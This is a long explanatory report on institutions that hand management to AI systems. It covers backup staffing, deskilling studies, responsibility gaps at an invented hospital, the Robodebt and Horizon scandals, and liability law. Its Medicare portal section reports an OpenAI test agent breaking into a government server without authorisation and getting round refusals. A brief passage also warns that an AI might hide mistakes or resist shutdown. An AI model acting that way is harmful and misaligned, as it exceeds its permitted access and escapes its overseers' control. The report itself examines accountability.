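Thousands of chickens in a closed shed produce so much heat that they can start dying within an hour if the fans stop on a hot day. EU Directive 98/58/EC therefore requires a backup system where animals depend on artificial ventilation, along with an alarm that farmers must test regularly. Farmers must also inspect automatic equipment at least once a day if it is essential to the animals' welfare. The directive doesn't require a spare milking system, and a farm that has replaced its milking parlour with robots may have no other way to milk the herd.

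An alarm helps only if somebody can respond in time. If a farmer has no staff because the AI manager made them unnecessary, and he lives 40 minutes away, he may arrive too late. He would need vents that open automatically or a neighbour with a key.

### Whether staff can still do the work

People may have lost the skills they need to take over from the AI. The best-known measurement is in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), which studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they switched it on or off depending on the date. The study compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth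 that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648.

The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this observational study compared two periods, and other things had changed between them. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) includes objections from Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI. He pointed out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. In a published reply to other critics, the researchers described their work as a way to generate hypotheses.

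Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the margin of error also allows for a real drop of about five percentage points. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a study of 4,712 patients at a Japanese centre, found no decline in detection in examinations without AI.

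Together, the three studies don't establish that a few months of AI assistance erodes skill, and they don't test what would happen at the invented hospital. The Polish doctors did 47 per cent of their later examinations without AI, so they still got plenty of practice. A duty manager whose AI system allocates all the routine beds gets no practice at allocating them. After two years she may not remember which wards can take a patient on oxygen, and a new duty manager may never have learned.

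Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, that losing practice at one task isn't harmful in itself, because people can spend the time on other parts of the job. They consider it unsafe when the institution doesn't keep the skills it needs for times when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduling practice with the AI off and measuring staff performance separately with and without it.

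A duty manager's weekly shift of allocating beds herself would also serve as this practice. Twice a year the invented hospital could run entirely by hand, with the AI manager ready to resume if patients were at risk. The trust should hold one of these drills on a busy winter night, because a drill on a quiet day would make the plan look better than it is. Once the trust is confident that people can cope safely, it should also include some who don't know the drill is coming. No study establishes how often drills need to happen, so the trust would have to hold them more often if performance slipped between them.

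### A day of decisions by hand

At six minutes each, the hospital's 1,200 daily decisions would take 120 hours of staff time. Five trained people working eight hours each can make 400 of them. The other 800 have to wait or be dropped, and the plan must list which decisions fall into each group. The table shows an example split.

| Decisions | Number a day | What staff do | Staff time that day |
|---|---|---|---|
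| Beds for emergencies, gaps in tonight's shifts | 150 | Decide within the hour | 15 hours |
| Other beds, tomorrow's rota, urgent supplies | 250 | Decide the same day | 25 hours |
| Routine supplies, later rotas | 500 | Delay for up to three days | None |
| Repeat orders, transfers for convenience | 300 | Use standing orders or drop them | None |

The five people have to cover the night as well as the day. If the urgent decisions arrive evenly, 50 come in during each eight-hour period and take one person five hours. One person could cover the night, with two in the day and two in the evening, but would have little spare time if a bus crash brought in 30 patients at midnight.

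The delayed decisions also build up. After three days there would be 1,500 of them, needing 150 hours of work. The same five people would take almost four days to clear them, even if they did nothing else. The plan is therefore reasonable for a day but poor for a week. By the third day the trust would need extra staff or have to postpone planned operations so that fewer patients needed beds.

Six minutes per decision is only a guess, which is another reason to hold drills. If staff needed nine minutes, the five of them would make about 267 decisions a day, enough to cover the urgent ones but fewer than half of those due the same day. The estimate could also be too pessimistic. An AI manager may rearrange beds all day even if that isn't necessary, while a human team might meet three times a day and settle 20 moves at once.

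### Paying for people and equipment that mostly wait

Keeping five people free every day would require 35 shifts a week, or seven full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. If each cost the trust £50,000 a year, the fallback would cost £350,000 a year. In a good year nobody would use it, so a finance director under pressure would find it easy to cut.

The trust could instead train 30 people who have other jobs, such as ward managers and administrators. Giving each person two eight-hour drills a year would take 480 hours in total and cost £14,400 at £30 an hour. This is far cheaper, but during an outage the wards would lose five people when they were busiest. The trust would also have to train replacements as people left.

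By default the operating body pays for backup arrangements, but it could ask the provider to contribute by supplying an offline copy of the records and taking part in drills. The provider will probably recover that cost through its price, but the operating body would at least know the price before signing. A farmer may be unable to afford a second milking system, so several farms could share a generator or a relief worker. Sharing works when one farm has a breakdown, but if all the farms use the same provider, its failure would leave them needing the same worker at the same time.

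Hospitals have a similar problem with agency staff, and no single hospital has much reason to pay for spare staff who would mainly help the region. Britain's electricity customers already share a cost like this. Their bills fund payments to power companies for having generating capacity available when supplies are tight. A regulator could let a water company recover the cost of trained operators through bills too, on condition that the company publishes its drill results. Otherwise, customers could end up paying for operators who are listed on the rota but aren't actually available.

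## Establishing who must explain a failure

Once staff have stopped the AI manager and made everyone safe, the people it harmed will want to know what happened. The operating body owes them an explanation even if it wasn't at fault, but it may not be able to give one.

Suppose that at 9 p.m. on a Sunday, ward 5 of the invented hospital is one nurse short for the night. The AI manager moves a nurse there from ward 3, which still has its minimum of four. It tells her and the duty manager beforehand, as its mandate requires, and neither objects. But nobody else on ward 3 that night knows how to look after a patient who breathes through a tube in his neck, and the trust keeps its training records in a database that the AI manager can't read. At 2 a.m. one such patient's tube blocks, and he suffers brain damage before help arrives. In the morning his daughter asks why the ward had no one who knew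 what to do.

### How the explanation gets lost

Everyone involved could give her a true but unhelpful answer. The chief nurse set each ward's minimum by counting nurses. The provider's engineers left out a field for special training because no customer had asked for one. The IT department had put off connecting the training database. The duty manager saw one routine notice among many, and the nurse assumed the AI manager had checked who else was on the ward.

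The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) explains that so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to determine who is responsible. Some people then escape blame while others are blamed unfairly. AI adds more contributors, such as the people who gathered the training data, wrote the free software libraries or ran the cloud service.

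An explanation can also be missing because nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that a machine that learns from its surroundings weakens both. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that no one is responsible for what they do. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument.

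An experienced ward manager could have predicted that a head count would miss a rare skill, so the nurse's move is a poor example of this. Matthias's worry would fit better if the AI manager had learned over several months that ward 3's nurses seldom objected to moves, and had begun choosing them first without instruction. Even then, the trust would have only a partial excuse. Habli and colleagues define the two conditions so that losing control excuses a person only if she wasn't reckless, and ignorance only if she wasn't negligent. A trust that knows its AI manager can behave unexpectedly, and still gives it the night rota, can't claim ignorance of the general risk.

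An institution sometimes explains a failure too quickly by blaming the nearest worker. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

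The duty manager could easily end up in that position. She had the formal authority to stop the move, but she may have had little time to review it. The invented hospital's two duty managers have a combined 5 hours and 40 minutes a day left after their other reviews. If the AI manager also sends them 200 notices a day, they have about 100 seconds for each, provided they do nothing else.

The worker nearest a failure has often done something wrong, which makes it easier to believe that the worker is to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. American investigators found that the software didn't account for people crossing outside marked crossings, and they criticised Uber's safety culture. They also found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the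 driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues, who use the crash to test their method, want organisations to define everyone's safety role before an accident, so that operators aren't blamed for decisions that others made.

### Four different gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap consists of at least four connected problems. The table gives an example of each at the invented hospital.

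| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because she intended the harm, foresaw it or could have controlled it | Everyone who contributed to the nurse's move has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her own actions to others | A nurse can't tell a patient why she moved him at midnight, because she followed a plan without knowing the reasons for it |
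| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its actions to a forum | An inspectorate asks why older patients wait longer, and only the provider's engineers know |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to carry it out | The project team watches waiting times, and nobody thinks it is their job to ask whether the wards are still safe at night |

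A trust can close one responsibility gap and leave the others open. If it disciplines the duty manager, it has found someone to blame, but the daughter still doesn't know why the ward lacked a trained nurse. She wouldn't find out from a screen showing how the AI manager ranked the available nurses either, because the ranking doesn't explain why the trust measured staffing by headcount. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against such "technical solutionism", which treats a social problem as a fault in the software.

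The active responsibility gap deserves the most attention before launch, because it exists before anyone is hurt. If someone on the project team had felt responsible for night staffing, she might have asked about the training records. Culpability gaps make the active responsibility gap harder to close, because people who expect to have a good excuse have less reason to take care.

### Whether a real gap remains

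*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts writers into three groups: those who doubt that AI creates responsibility gaps, those who accept that it does but aren't worried, and those who are worried. The sceptics can point out that people already answer for failures of ordinary equipment. When an infusion pump fails, its maker answers for the design, the hospital for maintenance and the nurse for the settings.

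This works well for the nurse's move. The chief nurse can explain the head count, the IT director the delay, and the provider the missing field. These were ordinary management decisions, and the daughter could understand them without knowing anything about language models.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, calls this reply "partly right". He agrees that people and organisations should answer for an AI system, but points out that the consequences reach them and not the system that chose the action. A human rota manager may ring the ward first because she knows she could lose her job over a careless move, whereas an AI manager has no career to lose. The trust's responsibility therefore affects what happens on a Sunday night only if it has already led the trust to put a control in place, such as software that blocks any move that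 would leave a ward without a skill its patients need.

DeBardeleben considers whether developers could make an AI system care about penalties. This could make matters worse, because such a system might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, accept that responsibility can disappear but deny that AI makes this inevitable. They blame design decisions about the technology and the institution. They call the result an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people overlook because they treat something that can't be responsible as if it could be. The trust running the invented hospital would create one if it wrote to the daughter, "The system reassigned a nurse in line with safe staffing levels." That sounds like an explanation, but it doesn't identify anyone she could question.

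Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for using AI in a public body. The body must keep clear and just lines of human accountability, ensure people can verify the system's output, and use AI only where this doesn't damage the body's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. They add that a person can fairly be held responsible only if she has room to make her own decisions and something to lose. A duty manager with 100 seconds for each notice has little room to make her own decisions, even though she has plenty to lose.

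Their account identifies much of what the trust did wrong, but it is less convincing about verification. They argue that staff can check whether a system works by comparing its inputs with its outputs, without understanding how it works internally. The nurse's move would have passed that check, because the rule required four nurses and ward 3 had four, so someone also had to question the rule. The theory is also hard to prove wrong, because after almost any accident an inquiry can find a design decision that would have prevented it.

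The case is hardest when nobody did anything wrong, so there is no bad decision to explain. Suppose the trust had connected the training records, required a trained nurse on ward 3 and tested the system thoroughly. The database wrongly listed another nurse as trained, an error no reasonable test would have found, and the patient suffered the same injury.

Baum and colleagues think the trust would still owe his daughter an answer. They discuss an opposing view from the philosopher David Shoemaker, who holds that people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement and they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. Nobody had that opportunity that night. Baum and colleagues reply that the trust's earlier chance to take precautions is enough, because taking precautions is a way of responding to the risk of harm. They call this strict answerability, by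 analogy with strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on fault.

The trust can answer the daughter without accepting blame. It could argue that its decision was right, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse. It could also deny that the move caused the injury, or acknowledge the harm and apologise. She keeps her full right to a reply even though the trust can't reconstruct what the AI manager took into account and the provider also owes her one. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that more responsibility for one party means less for another.

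This theory was built for one person who delegates, and the nurse's move shows why it is harder to apply to institutions. If the trust and the provider are both fully answerable, each may send the daughter a letter that dwells on the other's part. The trust should answer first, because it accepted her father as a patient and chose the provider. It also has to appoint a person to answer her questions on its behalf.

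Nyholm, Lang and a co-author, writing about opaque AI in health care, suggest that those involved should voluntarily accept some responsibility for harm they aren't strictly to blame for. The chief nurse in the invented hospital might well do this. But people are least likely to volunteer when a lawyer has advised them to keep quiet, so patients are better off if accepting responsibility is a duty.

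### Robodebt

Institutions were losing track of responsibility well before AI agents existed. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme nicknamed Robodebt recovered supposed welfare overpayments using simple arithmetic. It spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, and claimed benefits while out of work the other half, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when she had no work. The agency then expected her to disprove the debt. The Federal Court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

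Officials knew of the problem as early as 2014, when government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way might not comply with the law. An outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in 2018, but the department left its advice in draft. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases. The rulings weren't public, and the department neither appealed them nor changed the scheme.

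Ministers and department heads could have stopped the scheme, but the staff who complained about it could not. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but didn't get a full account of the legal advice. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. A fuller explanation came only in July 2023, from a royal commission that could demand documents and question ministers under oath.

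The people who received the debt notices suffered first and most. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct a total of 97 times. After initially declining, the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in February 2025 to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it.

Even a thorough public explanation doesn't guarantee that the institution will change. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors later found Services Australia, the welfare agency, had not fully carried out the commission's recommendations on data matching. The agency had also stopped matching data under a 1990 law and followed voluntary guidelines instead. It recorded neither a reason nor any legal advice, so a future inquiry would have little evidence of why it made that decision.

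### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's Post Office from 1999, was also ordinary software. Its errors could make a branch appear short of money. The Post Office held subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run its branches, responsible for the shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of those cases.

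Fujitsu's engineers knew the system had bugs. They could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, who had given expert evidence in its prosecutions, had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters didn't see that advice until 2020.

The Post Office could have stopped prosecuting, and Fujitsu could have corrected the evidence. Subpostmasters reported unexplained losses, but many recall the Post Office telling them that nobody else had the problem. They also had to overcome English law's presumption that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that contained most of that evidence. An employee who disputes an AI manager's account of her attendance could face the same difficulty.

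In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. The first volume of a public inquiry's report concluded in July 2025 that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original system could produce false data. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

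Subpostmasters went to prison, lost their businesses and went bankrupt. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. A former chief executive lost an honour, but when the first volume of the inquiry's report appeared, the police had not charged anyone at the Post Office or Fujitsu.

The Post Office had claimed to be the victim, investigated the alleged crime and prosecuted it. At each stage, the case depended on Horizon being right. The invented hospital's trust would be in a similar position if it disciplined the duty manager using only the AI manager's log.

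### The Medicare portal

The Medicare portal case did involve a modern AI agent, but the agent came from outside and had no management role. In June 2026 OpenAI set it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health body, it turned to a Services Australia portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

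Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

Neither organisation noticed the breach when it happened. OpenAI's security staff had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime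 minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

OpenAI could have stopped the agent if someone had been watching it. The portal refused some of the agent's requests, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, says in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* that the agent got round the refusals. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

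Albanese told the public on 24 September. In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, travelled to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts, and had since learned that it is better to tell those affected even when it knows only some of them. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

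The government's first account needed correcting too. In September the deputy prime minister said that the agents' dealings with several other official websites, including the health body's, appeared entirely normal. A later timeline in Information Age describes the failed attempt to get that body's unpublished data. The timeline draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released in November at a senator's request. In one message, the agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to make the breach public without both sides' consent.

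OpenAI apologised and had to explain itself to parliament. At the time of the October hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting such incidents mandatory. It plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The harm was small. OpenAI was able to explain the breach within months, largely because it had kept records of what its agents did and went back to read them.

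### Holding an inquiry

Before a trust switches on its AI manager, it should decide how it would investigate a failure. DeBardeleben argues that whatever proposes an action shouldn't be the only thing that approves and audits it. The same principle applies to an inquiry. At the invented hospital, neither the chief nurse nor the provider should lead the inquiry. A senior nurse from another hospital would be a better choice, working with an engineer who has no contract with the provider. Nobody should rely on an AI system built on the same model as the manager to analyse the log.

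Within the first hour, someone has to preserve the records, including the log, the mandate, the version of the model in use that night, the notices, the rota and a copy of the training database as it stood at 9 p.m. The trust should suspend automatic deletion and tell the provider in writing to keep its own records. It should also ask the nurses and the duty manager what they remember before they read the AI manager's report, which could influence their memories.

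The investigators can then reconstruct the decision, establishing for each step what the person or system knew, what else they could have done and how much time they had. Ryan and colleagues describe an older method in which analysts test each link between people with prompts such as "early", "late" and "never". Here, analysts would ask whether the notice reached the duty manager too late for her to act, and whether anyone ever told the provider that the wards needed particular skills. The investigators could also rerun the decision on a copy of the system with the training records added. If the AI manager then picked a different nurse, the missing data probably mattered. Connecting the database alone wouldn't have changed its choice if it picked the same nurse again.

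The next task is to name a person who must answer for each stage. Ryan and colleagues base their method on the statement that a particular actor is responsible for a particular decision, action or omission. If the trust lists these responsibilities before launch, it can find any that are unassigned before someone is hurt.

| Stage | Question about the nurse's move | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Why could the AI manager move nurses at night? | The executive named for the AI manager |
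| Mandate | Why did the minimum ignore training? | The chief nurse |
| Software | Why was there no field for special skills? | The provider's head of safety |
| Data | Why had nobody connected the training records? | The IT director |
| Supervision | How long did the duty manager have to read the notice? | The operations director |
| Inspection | Had earlier moves left a ward without a skill it needed? | The chair of the board's safety committee |

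The duty manager is a witness and isn't on the list, unless the inquiry finds that she had enough time and information to stop the move and didn't. Staff will be more willing to describe what happened if they know they will be treated this way. Ryan and colleagues recommend a "just culture", in which people can report incidents without fear of blame. That protection shouldn't cover anyone who hides evidence, as officials and companies did in the older cases, because hiding it would then be safer than telling the truth.

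The trust shouldn't wait for the inquiry to finish before speaking to the patient's family. In England, health care providers have a legal duty of candour. After a serious safety incident, they must tell the patient or the patient's representative as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what they know and apologise. An apology isn't in itself an admission of legal liability.

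On the Monday, the named executive could tell the daughter, "We moved a nurse from your father's ward and left nobody trained to look after his breathing tube. We don't yet know why our checks missed this. I will ring you on Friday, and you can call me before then." This leaves a lot unexplained, but it is better than a polished letter in three months. The trust should also search the log for other moves that left a ward without a skill it needed, and contact any patients who came to harm. They may not know that an AI manager was involved, and like the subpostmasters, each may think theirs was the only case.

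Finally, the trust should publish what it found. It can leave out details that would identify the patient, but it should include the rule that failed, the software version and any disagreement with the provider. The contract shouldn't let the provider veto or delay publication. Other hospitals that use the same system need to know quickly, so the trust should send them and the regulator an early warning and correct it later if necessary. Each change the trust promises needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it. Six months later, someone outside the trust should check and publicly report whether a ward can still lose its only trained nurse at 9 p.m. on a Sunday.

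## Deciding who pays for the harm

The inquiry may tell the daughter why ward 3 had no trained nurse, but her father could need paid care around the clock for the rest of his life. He can claim compensation from the trust that ran the ward, the provider that sold the AI manager, or both. He can't claim it from the AI manager, which has no money and isn't a person in law. To win, he usually has to prove more than a bad decision by the AI manager, and how much more depends on whom he sues and where he lives.

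### Negligence by the hospital or its staff

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, took less care than the law requires, and so caused his injury. A hospital owes its patients a duty of care, so the argument is usually about the other two points. English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. Quinn, in *Adapting to the Future*, explains that since a later case, Bolitho, courts can reject an accepted practice that has no logical basis.

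These tests work better for a doctor who relies on an AI system's diagnosis than for a trust that lets software move nurses at night, because there is hardly any accepted practice for letting software do this. The trust could argue that many hospitals set minimum staffing by the number of nurses alone. A court might still find that practice illogical on a ward where one patient breathes through a tube and only some nurses know how to clear it.

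The patient doesn't have to single out the duty manager or any other employee, because the trust is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence at work and would pay for a careless decision by any of them. He could also argue that the trust itself was careless in choosing, setting up or monitoring the AI manager. That is probably his best argument, because the trust let the AI manager move nurses before anyone had connected their training records.

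Quinn considers extending vicarious liability to AI, so that a hospital would be liable for the system's errors as it is for its clinicians'. Under present law, though, an employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, and software can't be careless in the legal sense. A court would instead have to ask what a careful human manager would have done. Quinn adds that when an outside company develops and runs the system, it is harder to say who is in the employer's position.

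### Duties that a hospital can't pass to a contractor

An organisation isn't normally liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but some duties are non-delegable, meaning it remains liable whoever does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old had suffered brain damage during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor, and the UK Supreme Court held that the education authority had a duty to ensure that whoever ran the lesson took care. This duty arises when an organisation takes charge of a vulnerable person who has no say in how it does its job, and delegates part of that job to someone else. A hospital patient fits this description well, so a hospital trust couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had bought a reputable AI system.

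Even under a non-delegable duty of this kind, the trust is usually liable only if someone was negligent. If the provider's engineers took reasonable care and the AI manager still took a dangerous action, the trust might not be liable under it.

An operating body might also argue that the AI is responsible for itself. The best-known attempt failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. According to another page of the website, they could not apply after travelling, and the airline refused a refund.

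Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and couldn't expect customers to check one page against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

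The decision doesn't bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem "only rather superficially", though he expected many similar cases. Air Canada also made its case badly, neither explaining why it shouldn't be liable nor producing the contract terms it relied on. A water company would still struggle to avoid the tribunal's reasoning if its AI manager told a customer the wrong date for disputing a bill. But Moffatt won by proving that the airline was careless, so the case doesn't make an operating body liable for every mistake its AI makes.

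### Claims against public bodies

English patients can sue a public hospital much as they would a private one, and a state scheme that hospital trusts pay into covers the damages. In the United States, governments are immune from lawsuits unless a statute allows them. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows many negligence claims against the federal government but excludes "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve judgement about public policy. A federal veterans' hospital could argue that deciding to use an AI manager was such a choice. That argument would be weaker if the hospital had failed to install a safety update its own rules required, because it had no choice.

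Some state laws could entirely block a claim over an AI manager's decision. Texas lets people sue public bodies for injuries caused by the use of tangible property, but in 1994 its Supreme Court held that the information in a patient's records isn't tangible. A patient injured by a staffing decision that software made from such records might therefore have no claim against a public hospital. Texas also caps a city's liability for one person's injury at $250,000. A private AI provider usually doesn't have these protections, so an injured patient may have more reason to sue the provider than the hospital.

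### Proving the cause when the model has changed

In a civil case, the patient has to show that his version of events is more likely than not. A medical expert would have to say that a trained nurse would probably have cleared the tube in time. The patient also has to link the nurse's absence to a defect or to someone's carelessness. That is harder if the provider has since replaced the model, or if the original model doesn't give the same answer every time. Quinn points out that opaque systems also make it harder to judge whether a decision was defensible, or whether the hospital could have foreseen the harm.

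Suppose the inquiry reran the decision on the original version of the model, with the training records connected, and the model picked a different nurse in 13 of 20 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be from 43 to 82 per cent, so the provider could argue that it might be below half. If the result were 130 out of 200, the range would be about 58 to 71 per cent, all above half. If the hospital had kept no copy of the original version, the patient would have to rely on a newer model, and the provider could argue that the test proved nothing about the old one.

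The patient's lawyer may be able to avoid this dispute. Emails about the delay in connecting the database, and the minutes of the meeting that set the head count, could show carelessness without anyone explaining how the model works.

### Lawsuits against American hospitals and software companies

Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who warned about "scope creep" in Utah, has studied hospitals' liability for AI with Neel Guha. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports her view that a poor but opaque model may lead to fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. She also thinks hospitals and clinicians may be more likely to be liable when a tool has a person in the loop, because the error may be connected to how the person used it. A hospital that cared only about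 avoiding lawsuits could therefore choose a worse, opaque model or take the person out of the loop.

Mello advises hospitals to monitor the riskiest tools most closely and to record which model version they are using. Mello also suggests that they consider telling patients about the AI, since a patient who feels uninformed may sue over informed consent as well as malpractice.

A case about ordinary hospital software resembles what happened on ward 3. A patient in Virginia suffered brain damage after surgery when staff didn't continuously monitor her oxygen level overnight. Her lawyers blamed the design of Cerner's ordering system, which they said had scheduled the monitoring for the next morning without making this clear to the doctor. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the claim against Cerner to continue, even though the doctor had placed the order.

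People harmed by an AI system's decisions may also be able to sue for breach of contract. In 2023, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut off elderly patients' nursing care. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the claim for breach of contract continue. The insurer's documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make such decisions. The judge didn't rule on whether the accusations were true, but a hospital that promises patients human decisions could face a similar claim if it lets an AI system decide instead.

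A provider can also face claims from its customers' staff and job applicants. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs, sue the software company Workday for discrimination. The judge reasoned that Workday might count as the employers' agent if they had delegated screening applicants to its software. An AI manager that ranked nurses for a hospital could expose its provider to similar claims.

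### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 directive and updates the rules for software. It treats software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as the system's manufacturer. Non-commercial open-source software is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

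Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the directive's introductory notes, a warning can't make an unsafe product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An AI provider therefore can't avoid liability merely because its system learned something dangerous after the sale. As long as the provider controls updates, it is also responsible for any defects they introduce.

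The patient still has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once he has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence in a form he can understand. The court must presume that the product was defective if the provider doesn't comply, or if the product breaches a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, including by lacking a log that the law requires. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, he only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The provider can challenge these presumptions, but missing logs would no longer protect it as they might in Mello's American example.

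For the ward 3 patient, the hard question would be whether the AI manager was defective. The provider would say that the trust asked for four nurses and the software left four. The patient would reply that people expect hospital staffing software to record who can look after a breathing tube. A court could reasonably accept either argument. If the software had a field for this but the hospital's database wrongly listed a nurse as trained, the software probably wasn't defective, and he would have to seek compensation elsewhere. The provider could also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law rules out this defence.

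A trust can itself become a manufacturer under the directive if it develops a product for its own use, or if it substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* suggests that training an AI on an organisation's own data could count as such a modification. A hospital should get legal advice before retraining its AI manager on ten years of bed records.

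The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or pure economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or damage to the claimant's property. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property they use exclusively for work. Whether they can claim for pain and suffering depends on national law.

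The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but an update or continued learning that substantially changes an AI system can bring it under the new rules. The new rules don't bind Britain, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the 1985 directive. Lawyers disagree about whether software that isn't part of a physical object counts as a product under that Act.

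### How many countries have complied

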